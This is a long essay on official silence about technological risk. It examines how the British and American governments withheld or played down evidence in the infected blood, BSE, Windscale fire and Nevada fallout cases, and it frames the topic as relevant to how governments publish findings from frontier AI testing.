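# Official silence about technological risk: what governments withheld, what followed, and what it means for frontier AI

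## What counts as official silence about a technological risk?

Official silence occurs when a government has evidence of a risk but withholds that evidence or plays the risk down. Governments have done this with radiation, infected blood, industrial poisoning and reactor accidents, in some cases for decades. Public inquiries have since pieced together what happened from internal papers and witnesses. The subject now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because governments test these models and decide how much of their findings to publish.

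A known risk is a danger for which officials held credible evidence at the time, even if they thought it unlikely. The bar is this low because officials should not wait for certainty before taking precautions. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined how the British health service gave tens of thousands of patients blood and blood products carrying HIV or hepatitis, makes this argument in *The Report* (2024) with the example of evacuating a coast when there is credible evidence that a hurricane may strike. Reassurance is an official statement that something is safe which leaves out known reasons for doubt. Exposure is when the public learns of the risk and learns that officials had known about it.

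Whether officials kept silent is a separate question from whether they were right to do so. Some information deserves protection, and the inquiry itself allowed for "a proper reason for secrecy".

### Forms of silence

The most formal way to withhold a finding is to classify it. In 1947 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, wanted staff to mark as secret any paper on human experiments that might have "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to a memo quoted in the Deseret News article *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). A reviewer of one such paper, on injecting people with plutonium, warned that it would have a very poor effect on the public and might bring a devastating lawsuit, according to a document on the Department of Energy's website. The *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on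 Human Radiation Experiments, found that the Commission used these reasons internally while saying publicly that only national security justified secrecy. Around 1950 officials also told people at discussions of defence medical research that the information was not classified, but that they should still keep it from the press and public.

Official silence can result from delay, without any order to withhold information. Britain began screening blood donations for hepatitis C in September 1991, but the government did not decide until January 1995 to trace patients whom earlier donations might have infected. In the meantime, some of those patients went untreated and did not know they could infect others.

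Officials can also publish a summary without the damaging part. In 2006 the British government released a report on its past efforts to make the country self-sufficient in blood products, and the Infected Blood Inquiry found that redrafting had hidden significant information. Reassurance goes further than omission because it gives people a reason to stop asking questions. In 1983 the government said there was "no conclusive proof" of a link between AIDS and blood products.

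The remaining form of official silence is choosing not to investigate. NASA, which also researches aviation, surveyed some 24,000 airline pilots about safety incidents, then stopped the project. The answers went unused for two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*. Psychologists call this deliberate ignorance, which Brown and Walasek, in the collection *Deliberate Ignorance*, define as a conscious choice not to seek or use information that would cost almost nothing to get and might bring large benefits. In the same collection, Teichman and colleagues mention that ignorance can offer an official "plausible deniability", because a person who never learned of a danger can avoid responsibility for it. They add that an agency can be ignorant as a body even when some of its members know of the danger. Every government leaves most things unstudied,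 so a failure to investigate counts as official silence only where some evidence had already given officials a reason to look.

### Competitiveness, panic and the dual mandate

In the documented cases, officials repeatedly had two motives for silence: protecting the competitiveness of an industry, a country's exports or a national programme, and avoiding panic. NASA cited both when it refused the Associated Press's freedom of information request for a survey of pilots that had cost more than $11 million. It said release "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines. *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says*, published by AviationPros, cites an unnamed source who said pilots had reported at least twice as many near mid-air collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring systems showed.

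*Committee Members to NASA* (2007), from the House Committee on Science and Technology, records that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, reversed the refusal at a hearing that October and promised to release the data. Members had found the worry about public confidence unconvincing because other aviation safety databases were already open and held more alarming detail. Griffin disowned the letter's wording and, as SpaceNews reported, cited instead the agency's legal duty to protect pilots' confidentiality and commercial information that companies had volunteered. That duty was real, but it called for removing names and could hardly justify withholding everything. The episode also shows that a written motive may be one official's clumsy phrasing. It is good evidence of what someone in the agency considered an acceptable reason, but weaker evidence of why the agency acted.

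Officials can use "fear of panic" to describe two different fears. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials worried that people might not understand the information and would overreact. They also worried that people would understand it, and that their first reaction would undermine support for programmes policymakers thought essential. This second worry is a fear of losing public support rather than of panic in the ordinary sense, so it should be classed as protecting a national programme even when officials describe it as concern for public calm.

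Alongside both motives, officials have also wanted to avoid liability and embarrassment. The 1947 memo mentioned lawsuits, and the Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that successive governments hid much of the truth "to save face and to save expense". Senator John Kerry said that officials had classified a large set of files on missing American servicemen more often than not to hide "negative political information, not secrets". The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy quoted his remark in its *Chairman's Foreword*.

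A body has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and protect the public from it. This combines the two main motives for silence, because public alarm threatens the industry the body must promote. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, answered to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear energy. The sociologist John Downer's *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014), a study of how experts explained the disaster away, cites evidence that NISA had declined to adopt new international standards because it feared undermining public trust in the industry. Adopting a stricter rule would have meant admitting that the old one was too weak. Downer warns against treating this as peculiar to Japan, since reports of regulatory failure abound in every country that has both nuclear power and a free press. A dual mandate is a reason to look for official silence,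 but does not prove it.

### What officials knew, what they said, and why

Every case raises the same questions about what officials knew and when, what they told the public, and why. The British handling of AIDS in blood products shows how much the answers depend on dates.

People with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, relied on concentrates made from the pooled plasma of many donors. In July 1982 Harold Gunson, a doctor in the blood service, told the health department that blood might transmit AIDS. On 26 April 1983 Arthur Bloom, a leading haemophilia specialist, reported a probable case in a young man treated in Cardiff. The "no conclusive proof" line dates from 3 May. A day later the Haemophilia Society published a statement in which Bloom said he knew of no proven case among the country's own haemophilia patients. On 9 May Spence Galbraith, of the national disease surveillance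 centre, advised the department to withdraw all products made from blood donated in the United States after 1978. In July an expert committee decided against suspending imports. By September 1984, 34 per cent of the people with haemophilia who had been tested for the virus were positive.

The first draft of the "no conclusive proof" line also said that the evidence did suggest what nobody had yet proved. Public statements left this qualification out, and the inquiry found no record of any civil servant objecting. The line was literally true, but the inquiry concluded that patients and doctors will have heard "no proof" and carried on with the treatment.

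This was a withheld doubt, meaning that officials said something true or at least arguable and left out evidence against it. In a lie, officials assert the opposite of what they know, as when the Atomic Energy Commission denied sponsoring experiments on humans while its Isotopes Division publicly advertised the success of such research. In an honest mistake, officials weigh the evidence in good faith and share it, but turn out to be wrong.

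Few real cases fit neatly into one category. Some of the Americans who used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants for fallout research reasoned that they were not actively deceiving anyone because they were telling partial truths. Officials can also sincerely believe that something is safe while staying silent about the reasons for doubt. The BSE Inquiry, in *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), cleared British ministers of lying about "mad cow" disease because they had believed the risk to humans was remote, but it still judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

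Officials can become overconfident even when nobody deceives them. Downer describes how a claim about nuclear safety combines many smaller claims from different specialists. Each loses its uncertainties as it passes from one group to the next, so the people at the end see only a firm number. The Infected Blood Inquiry found a similar problem in health departments, where civil servants relied on clinicians for facts that the clinicians had taken from civil servants. It also found that clinicians and officials often did not know the truth about a risk, would not admit that, and settled on "a more comfortable 'truth'" with no adequate basis. This falls somewhere between a lie and an honest mistake, because the officials concealed their own ignorance.

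A mistake can also become harder to excuse when it is repeated. For years, British governments said that infected patients had received the best treatment available. The inquiry could find no factual basis for this claim, and by the time officials made it, more than a thousand people had AIDS from the treatment. Whatever the person who first made the claim believed, those who repeated it had strong reason to check it.

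Motive is the hardest of the three questions, because outsiders can often establish what officials knew and said but have to guess why. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Obama administration seriously understated the rate of the leak while credible independent experts were giving far higher figures. *Why Do Governments Cover Up the Truth About Environmental Disasters?* (Legal Planet, 2011) offers wishful thinking as a possible explanation, since the political damage grows with the size of the disaster, but reaches no firm answer.

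### Governments and companies

Official silence differs from a company's concealment of its own hazards and from the manufacture of doubt. In the standard example of manufactured doubt, as Downer recounts, cigarette companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer long after they had accepted it in private. Doubt helped them by delaying regulation. Nuclear authorities, in Downer's account, have tended to err in the other direction and present contestable claims about safety as settled facts. The contrast is useful but incomplete, because a government's claim of "no conclusive proof" was also an appeal to doubt, and it worked much as the tobacco companies' did.

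More fundamentally, people are entitled to expect more of a government than of a company. Customers discount advertisements, but when a health department states a fact, the whole point, as the Infected Blood Inquiry put it, is that others should be able to rely on it. A government can also classify papers and set the rules that a company must follow. Both governments and companies can benefit from not knowing. *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance*, a paper with case studies on drug side effects and the US drug regulator, argues that ignorance helps institutions deny liability after a crisis.

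Companies and governments can also work together, with companies supplying the message and officials lending it authority. After Fukushima, the *Guardian* published internal emails which, in Downer's summary, showed the nuclear firms Areva, EDF Energy and Westinghouse working closely with the British government to play down the accident and protect plans for new plants. In one, a civil servant wrote of the need to show that the events in Japan, "whilst looking dramatic", were part of the safety processes of a 1960s reactor. According to Farmers Weekly, in *BSE*, the British meat industry's promotional body had earlier sent government advisers model answers to questions about mad cow disease. Such contact can be proper, because a government needs technical information from the companies that run the plants. It becomes official silence when officials pass on the industry's reassurance but leave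 out reasons for doubt that they know about.

### Limits of the evidence

Researchers can study only the silences that were eventually broken. The Associated Press learned of the NASA survey from an anonymous insider, without whom the data might still be withheld. In late 1993 congressional auditors reported thirteen secret releases of radiation by the US government, and the defence and energy departments found many more when they searched their own files. Most known cases also come from countries where courts, inquiries and the press can force governments to release documents.

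Cases are also more likely to become known when they cause harm. Britain held an inquiry into infected blood, announced only in 2017, because thousands of people had fallen ill and survivors had campaigned for decades. Silence about a danger that never materialised would have produced no victims and probably no inquiry. The NASA survey may come close to an example. Clint Oster, an aviation expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot survey on safety*, criticised the agency for mishandling the project but felt no more anxious about flying. Known cases can therefore show how official silence happens and what followed when it came out, but not how often it ends in disaster.

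Hindsight also makes weak warnings look strong. Geologists had long known that a tsunami like that of 2011 struck the Fukushima area in 869, and the data suggested that such waves return about once in a thousand years. Before the disaster, this meant a chance of roughly 0.1 per cent in any given year, or about 4 per cent over forty years of a plant's life, and it was one of many hazards that needed attention. Four per cent is still far too high for an event that can melt three reactors, so allowing for hindsight does not excuse anybody here, but it changes the charge from ignoring a coming disaster to tolerating too large a risk. The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote at the time, such as Galbraith's letter of May 1983, and to compare it with the expert advice that pointed the other way.

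Even records from the time can be incomplete. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that somebody had deliberately destroyed relevant documents. When the American radiation committee examined the secret collection of human tissue in the early 1950s, it found clear written evidence that officials were thinking about public relations, but had trouble finding any national security reason on paper. Surviving participants interviewed in 1995 also found it hard to reconstruct one. There may never have been such a reason, or it may have seemed too obvious to write down.

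## What happened when Britain reassured the public about beef?

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow" disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through British herds in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, although they knew by early 1988 that some of their officials feared the disease might infect people. It did, causing variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), which has killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips spent more than two and a half years establishing what officials had known and said.

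### The disease and how it spread

BSE belongs to a family of diseases that includes scrapie, which affects sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which affects people. Most researchers attribute them to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold. The damage slowly leaves the brain full of tiny holes. Ordinary cooking does not destroy prions, and no treatment stops these diseases. Cattle usually carry BSE for about five years before they stumble or behave strangely, so an animal that looks healthy can go to slaughter with infection in its brain and spinal cord.

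The epidemic grew because farmers were feeding cattle the remains of other cattle. Rendering plants cooked slaughterhouse waste into meat and bone meal, which feed companies mixed into concentrates for dairy cows as cheap protein. Tissue from one infected cow could reach many farms, and some of the animals infected there later went to rendering plants too. The inquiry called this practice, "unchallenged over decades", a recipe for disaster. Baroness Hayman, an agriculture minister, read that conclusion to the House of Lords on the day the inquiry reported, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. Lord Phillips thought the disease had probably begun with a new mutation in cattle, or possibly sheep, in the early 1970s.

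Ordinary CJD affects about one person in a million each year, mostly in later life. The variant that came from BSE affected much younger people. It often began with depression or anxiety, progressed to unsteadiness and dementia, and killed most patients in little more than a year. When the inquiry finished, over 80 people were dead or thought to be dying, "most of them young", according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000).

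### From the first cases to the offal ban, 1986 to 1989

Pathologists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified BSE as a new disease in November 1986. A month later Raymond Bradley, the laboratory's head of pathology, warned colleagues in a confidential minute that a cattle form of scrapie could severely damage exports and might have consequences for humans too. During the first half of 1987 the State Veterinary Service, the government's vets, stopped its staff from making the disease public. Vets do not report cases of a disease they have not heard of, and the inquiry found that the embargo had slowed the collection of data on how far BSE had spread. It also found that the embargo should not have happened.

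At first, ministers did not know about BSE either. Lord Jopling, agriculture minister until June 1987, told the Lords that nobody had informed him of the disease while he was in office, and that he had left within days of the department's ministers hearing of it.

By the end of 1987 John Wilesmith, the laboratory's head of epidemiology, had correctly traced the disease to meat and bone meal, but this did not settle whether people could catch it. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told the Commons that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health, and had not told the public (Hansard, 2001). Brown's account calls for caution because he was a Labour minister describing a Conservative government. But he repeatedly declined when other members, including one on his own side, invited him to go further than the inquiry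 had.

In March 1988 the agriculture ministry consulted the government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, and ministers then appointed a small group of scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. In July the government banned the feeding of cattle and sheep remains to cattle and sheep. In August, on the Southwood group's early advice, it began to destroy cattle that showed symptoms. Until then, for the 21 months since the pathologists' discovery, farmers could legally sell visibly sick cows for human food.

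The Southwood report, published in February 1989, concluded that the risk to humans was remote. It assumed that BSE was scrapie in a new host, and people had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm. It expected cattle to be a "dead-end host" that would not pass the disease on, and forecast 17,000 to 20,000 cases, about a tenth of the eventual number. The report warned that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". In a passage that Baroness Miller read to the Lords in 2000, it also said that "it would be prudent to change agricultural practice" to close off new routes for disease.

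Ministers repeated the report's description of the risk as "remote" but left out its warning. For years they cited the report as though it had settled the matter, when the scientists had offered only a provisional opinion based on little evidence.

In its report, the group also advised manufacturers to keep certain kinds of offal out of baby food, and officials had no good explanation of why everyone else should go on eating it. In June 1989 the government announced a ban on using the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old in human food. The ban took effect in England and Wales that November. It was people's main protection against infected animals that still looked healthy, but ministers presented it as an extra precaution that went beyond what the science required.

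### From the cat to the announcement, 1990 to 1996

In May 1990 vets in Bristol found a spongiform brain disease in a Siamese cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the case weakened the comparison with sheep behind the judgement that the risk to people was "remote". Experimenters had passed BSE to mice in 1988, but the cat had presumably caught its disease from its food.

On 16 May Acheson declared that everyone could eat British beef safely, including children and hospital patients. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of press cameras. Both men had reason to be confident, since the offal ban was supposed to have taken the dangerous tissue out of food. But anyone watching Gummer would have concluded that beef was harmless in itself, not that its safety depended on slaughterhouse workers removing that tissue properly. The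 inquiry later criticised ministers for this. As Brown summarised the criticism for the Commons, they should have stressed the importance of the protective measures, but had instead given the impression that BSE posed no risk to humans.

That September, after experimenters had infected a pig by injecting it with tissue from sick cattle, the government banned the same offal from all animal feed. Acheson's successor, Kenneth Calman, still repeated in 1993 that beef was safe. In 1995 doctors diagnosed CJD in teenagers, who almost never get the ordinary form of the disease. That December the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to humans, and the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was no conceivable risk. Major's statement was defensible as a claim about proof, but Dorrell's went well beyond what any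 scientist could have supported. Brown concluded from the inquiry that ministers should not have given assurances that went beyond their officials' advice.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the Commons that the national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh had found ten cases of a new form of the disease in people under 42, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989. Officials do not seem to have withheld this finding, and the inquiry judged that the scientists had reached it as early as was reasonably possible. But the government was unprepared for it. According to Brown, many of those handling BSE had made no contingency plans because they had hoped and believed that nobody would ever find a link with human health.

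### How reassurance weakened the precautions

The offal ban depended on careful manual work. Slaughterhouse workers on a fast production line split each carcass along the spine and had to remove the whole spinal cord before an inspector passed the meat. Any pieces they left behind could end up in mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from bones under pressure and that manufacturers used in cheap burgers and sausages.

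Workers and inspectors had little reason to think any of this mattered, because the government had told them, along with everyone else, that beef was safe and that the ban was an additional precaution. The inquiry concluded that officials had failed to communicate the possible risk to humans both to the public and "to those whose job it was to implement and enforce the precautionary measures". When government vets made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed. Ministers banned the recovery of meat from cattle spines that December, six years after the offal ban.

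The reassurance therefore helped make beef less safe. Scientific advisers considered beef safe on the assumption that slaughterhouses were removing the offal. Ministers told the public that beef was safe without mentioning this assumption, and slaughterhouses grew careless about a rule that seemed to have no serious purpose. The advisers did not find out in time because officials had not always given them a full picture of how well the rules were working, as Brown told the Commons (Hansard).

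Similar failures occurred with animal feed, where the harm is easier to see. According to Farmers Weekly's account of the inquiry's findings, feed companies flouted the offal ban, and thousands more cattle became infected in the early 1990s as a result. This was partly due to honest ignorance, as officials realised only later that half a gram of infected material could give a cow the disease, so traces of pig or poultry feed left in a mill's machinery could contaminate the next batch for cattle. The rules began to work after the government tightened them and a new national body, the Meat Hygiene Service, took over enforcement from local authorities.

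Reassurance was one of several causes of lax enforcement. The inquiry also blamed the government's enthusiasm for deregulation, and local authorities had many other duties. The damage to cattle is well established. The mechanism for harm to humans is convincing, but nobody knows how many people caught variant CJD from meat that should have been free of offal, since the government's scientific advisers attributed the first ten cases to food eaten before the ban existed.

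The government's silence also harmed people by taking a choice away from them. No rule kept the brain and spinal cord of visibly sick cattle out of food until August 1988, or those of infected cattle that still looked healthy until November 1989. Somebody who knew what the pathologists knew could have stopped buying cheap processed beef, but hardly anyone outside the government had that chance.

### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

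The inquiry published its findings on 26 October 2000, in 16 volumes and some 4,000 pages. It had cost £27 million, according to the Daily Telegraph article *Whitehall condemned over BSE*. Its remit was to judge the government's response by what was known at the time, and by that standard it was fairly lenient. It found that most of those responsible had emerged "with credit" and that their measures were sensible, though sometimes late and badly enforced.

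The inquiry cleared the government of lying but criticised its campaign of reassurance. It found that ministers and officials were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction" and had "followed an approach whose object was sedation". Brown told the Commons more bluntly that the government had not trusted the public to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty.

The Independent quoted a passage about the officials: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Many of them could still see, objectively, that a potential risk existed. In this report's terms, BSE was a known risk, because officials had credible grounds for concern and took expensive precautions in response. Their public statements were cases of withheld doubt. Baroness Hayman, who read the criticism in much the same way, told the Lords that the campaign had no malevolent intention but that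 it had been inappropriate not to disclose that some people held dissenting views.

Fear of alarming the public also affected the scientists. The inquiry recommended that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" to avoid causing worry, and The Independent reported that the inquiry found this had happened repeatedly during the epidemic. Ministers who sincerely relied on their advisers were therefore relying on advice already softened for the public. Scientists who disagreed with the official line "tended to be treated with derision", in Brown's words.

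Some members of Parliament thought the inquiry had been too kind. Paul Tyler, a Liberal Democrat who had been asking about BSE since 1992, told the Commons that the government's answers had been misleading and that the inquiry had not settled whether this was deliberate. Ian Gibson, a Labour member, asked whether senior civil servants had pressed scientists to suppress their data. Brown replied that the inquiry had made no such finding, but that it had rejected the evidence of two former cabinet ministers on contingency planning and on communication between departments. The inquiry criticised individuals by name, but Lord Phillips said that anyone hoping for "villains or scapegoats" should go away disappointed. The parents of Victoria Lowther, an early victim from Carlisle, studied the findings, concluded that they raised more questions than they answered, and asked through their member of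 Parliament why nobody was standing trial.

### Did the government put producers first?

Newspapers gave different accounts of why the government had reassured people. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that ministers and officials had acted to prevent a consumer panic and "to protect British beef exports". The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* attributed the reassurances to fear of alarming the public and a belief that the risk was remote. The Daily Telegraph reported that an obsession with preventing panic had delayed protection for both consumers and the farming industry, implying that the policy harmed farmers rather than helped them.

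The inquiry concluded that it was not the agriculture ministry's policy "to lean in favour of agricultural producers to the detriment of the consumer", which is closer to the second and third accounts. This finding rules out a policy of sacrificing consumers to farmers, but it does not show that officials never thought about trade. Bradley put exports first among the concerns in a minute of December 1986.

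The ministry was also responsible both for the farming industry and for the safety of much of what the industry sold. Officials who believed beef was safe would have seen no conflict between the two duties, because reassuring the public would help farmers without harming consumers. They could serve producers' interests without ever deciding to put them first. The government later moved food safety to an independent Food Standards Agency, which implies that it no longer thought one ministry should do both jobs.

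### What the crisis cost

Variant CJD had killed 80 people in Britain by October 2000 and 86 by the following February. Deaths peaked in 2000 and then declined, and the total has stood at 178 for several years. In the late 1990s nobody could rule out a far larger epidemic, because the disease can take a decade or more to appear. Ministers refused to forecast a figure.

BSE had killed about 179,000 cattle by 2000, and the government had destroyed another 4.4 million as a precaution, according to The Telegraph. That is about 25 animals destroyed for each one the disease killed. Taxpayers had spent more than £5 billion on safeguards, compensation and aid to the beef industry. The government also paid £25,000 to each affected family as interim compensation and set up a national fund for patients' care.

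A week after Dorrell's announcement, the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide. It allowed limited trade to resume in August 1999, but normal exports did not return until 2006. Protecting exports had been one of the first reasons for keeping quiet, yet British farmers lost all their foreign markets for more than three years.

Most of the £5 billion would have been spent on controlling BSE even if ministers had been fully open, but some of it seems to have resulted from lost public confidence. In March 1996 the government's scientific advisers asked only that slaughterhouses debone meat from older cattle under supervision. Beef sales then collapsed and retailers wanted stricter measures, so the government banned cattle over 30 months old from human food. That ban led to most of the precautionary slaughter. The inquiry found that the public felt betrayed and that confidence in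 official statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE".

### Was the risk remote on the science of 1989?

The government's defenders have a good case for 1989. Two centuries of experience with scrapie gave grounds for thinking that people were safe, and no patient anywhere was known to have caught a brain disease from cattle. Ministers asked independent scientists, who told them the risk was remote. Ministers then went further than the scientists advised and banned offal from all human food, years before the first human case, and the ban almost certainly saved lives. Lady Byford, speaking for the Conservatives in 2000, asked the Lords to remember what was known when ministers took these decisions. The inquiry did so, and found that even the mistaken theory that BSE came from scrapie had been reasonable.

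But the reasoning had a weakness that people could see at the time. If BSE was scrapie, it had just crossed from sheep into cattle for the first time known, and a disease that has changed hosts once may do so again. The Southwood group's warning about "extremely serious" implications was in print from the start. The cat then showed that another species could fall ill, and after May 1990 the record of scrapie in sheep could no longer support the same confidence. The minister who called the risk remote in February 1989 was reporting the best advice available, but that excuse was gone by December 1995, when teenagers were dying of CJD and a minister still said there was no conceivable risk.

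The defence also addresses only what officials believed, while the main charge against them is that they left out important information. They could have told the public in 1989 that scientists thought the danger was small but were not certain, and that every slaughterhouse therefore had to remove the brain and spinal cord without fail. All of this was true on the evidence they had. Saying it might have hurt beef sales, perhaps badly, and farmers would have borne the loss over a risk that most experts expected to come to nothing. Officials were entitled to take that loss seriously, but they were poorly placed to weigh it because they had never considered what would happen to the same farmers if the experts were wrong.

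## What happened when nuclear weapons programmes hid their accidents and fallout?

In the 1950s the British and American governments hid radiation dangers from their own citizens to protect their nuclear weapons programmes. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the inquiry report on the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale while he was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States. In Nevada, the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded about a hundred bombs in the open air between 1951 and 1962 and told people living downwind that they were safe. Unlike the ministers who defended British beef to prevent panic, these officials were protecting their country's position in an arms race and could appeal to national security, usually the strongest argument for secrecy.

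The main danger in both cases came from iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that reactors and nuclear explosions produce. It settles on pasture, cows eat it, and it passes into their milk. The thyroid, a gland in the neck that needs iodine, absorbs it from the milk and can later develop cancer. Children are most at risk because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids. But iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1 per cent remains after eight weeks. Families who know about the contamination can avoid most of the danger by giving up fresh milk for a couple of months.

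### The Windscale fire

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a large block of graphite holding uranium fuel, cooled by air that fans blew through it. Neutrons from the uranium knocked carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stored energy that could escape later as sudden heat. The operators occasionally warmed the graphite to release this energy gradually, a procedure called a Wigner release.

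During a Wigner release in the week of 7 October 1957, the operators thought the graphite was cooling too soon and heated it a second time. Fuel overheated and caught fire. Daxue Sun writes that a witness at the inquiry defended the decision by saying staff had reheated the pile several times before "with no serious ill effects". Staff put the fire out with water on 11 October.

The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). Officials tested local milk and banned its distribution wherever the iodine exceeded a limit they had set to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 20 rad. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and natural sources give a person about 0.1 rad a year.) The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected strip of coast, and some three million litres of milk were discarded.

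Officials also measured the thyroids of 125 people in that area, 29 of them children. Most of the children had received a few rad, and the highest dose was 16 rad, so some contaminated milk had evidently got through. McNally and colleagues cite an estimate that a perfectly effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose to people in Cumbria within 50 km of the fire. The government told people about the most urgent danger but held back the full account of how the fire had happened.

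### Macmillan and the Penney report

The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb. The other members were the deputy director of the Authority's research establishment and two professors from the Authority's panel of engineering consultants, according to Hansard (1957). The committee began work on 17 October and reported on 28 October. When a Labour MP, Harold Davies, later asked for an independent committee, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

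Macmillan received Penney's report just after returning from Washington, where, as Sun recounts, he had repaired the alliance after the Suez crisis of 1956. American law had restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information since 1946, and President Eisenhower had now agreed to ask Congress to relax the law. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it as it stood might put Congress's consent at risk.

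According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the Cabinet that publishing the report on the 1957 Windscale fire would not be in the public interest. He ordered a rewritten version, and officials tried to recover every copy of the original. On 8 November he presented a White Paper to the Commons, saying he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard (1957)). He disclosed that it contained a "less technical version" of the report, so an attentive MP could have inferred that a fuller one existed.

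Macmillan also told the House that there was no evidence of "any significant harm to any person, animal or property". This was accurate, but the fire had happened only four weeks earlier, and cancers caused by radiation usually take years to appear. As with the "no conclusive proof" line on AIDS and blood products, listeners could easily mistake a lack of evidence of harm for proof of safety.

Macmillan added that the accident had no bearing on the civil nuclear power stations then under construction, because they worked differently. This claim was reasonable. Alfred Robens, a Labour MP, asked him to stress the point because of the "tremendous importance of the export value" of such stations, and Macmillan thanked him for raising it. The exchange shows that members of both main parties were thinking about the new industry's customers as well as the people living near its plants.

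The government released the full report in January 1988 under the thirty-year rule for official papers. It described operators who had no proper manual for a Wigner release and thermometers placed for normal running, which could miss the hottest graphite during a release. The committee concluded that staff had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. Michael Spicer, an energy minister, told the Commons that the new papers contained nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard (1988)). That may have been nearly true by then, though it does not excuse what Macmillan withheld in 1957. The White Paper had given the basic cause, and researchers had published much more over the following thirty years.

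The Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, told reporters that the instruction had come "from a high political level" and mainly concerned how full disclosure would affect American perceptions. The Los Angeles Times also reported that members of a US atomic energy team had received information from the original inquiry. These officials heard about its findings soon after the fire, but the British public had to wait thirty years for the report.

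### How many cancers did Windscale cause?

Nobody has identified individual cancers that the fire caused. Researchers instead add up the estimated doses to everyone affected and multiply the total by the risk per unit of dose. One such calculation tentatively suggested about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, including about eight among people in the affected parts of Cumbria. Estimates covering all the radioactive material released suggest about 100 fatal and 90 non-fatal cancers.

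McNally and colleagues used health records to count the thyroid cancers that people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 developed between 1981 and 2020. These people were young children or not yet born at the time of the fire. The 4,709 people born in the two more contaminated areas had five cases, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of the county, where contamination was lowest. The worst-affected area had no cases, but only 643 people in the study were born there.

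With so few cases, the true rate in the contaminated areas could have been anywhere from 0.25 to 1.5 times the county's normal rate. The study also did not count cancers diagnosed before 1981. It makes a large local excess unlikely but could easily have missed a few extra cases. The fire probably did less harm than people feared in 1988, partly because of the milk ban.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission told people downwind

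The Nevada tests released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, roughly 3,000 times as much as the Windscale fire. Most of it came from explosions between 1952 and 1957. In 1948 an air force meteorologist had advised that an east coast site would be better because winds over the United States blow mostly from the west. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission chose Nevada in 1950 partly because it was close to the weapons laboratories. Ortmeyer and Makhijani worked for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of the weapons programme, but they relied largely on the Commission's own papers.

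Until Congress abolished it in 1974, the Commission had to develop weapons, encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from the dangers of both. In the 1950s it said publicly that the tests posed no hazard to people living outside the site. A pamphlet it gave residents in 1957 told them to expect reports of Geiger counters going crazy and not to be bothered by them. Andersen's *Atomic Test Case* quotes Helen Nisson, who lived some 125 miles downwind and recalled that people were encouraged to get up and watch the blasts, and that "the Government kept saying that it wouldn't hurt us". Her son Sheldon was five when the tests began and died of leukaemia before they ended.

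In May 1953, fallout from a test called Harry drifted over St George, Utah, causing the worst known contamination of a town. Officials asked residents to stay indoors for a few hours but said nothing about milk, which would remain dangerous for weeks. The Public Health Service took a milk sample from a carton in a shop, although most people in the area kept their own cows or bought milk from neighbours. One of its fallout monitors later recalled that the laboratory method of the time treated milk with an acid that removed any iodine before the measurement.

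A federal judge who later heard the residents' case found that officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern", which suggests that the poor sampling was not just incompetence. A judge on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit quoted this finding approvingly in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Choosing not to test the milk counts as official silence if the officials already had reason to suspect it.

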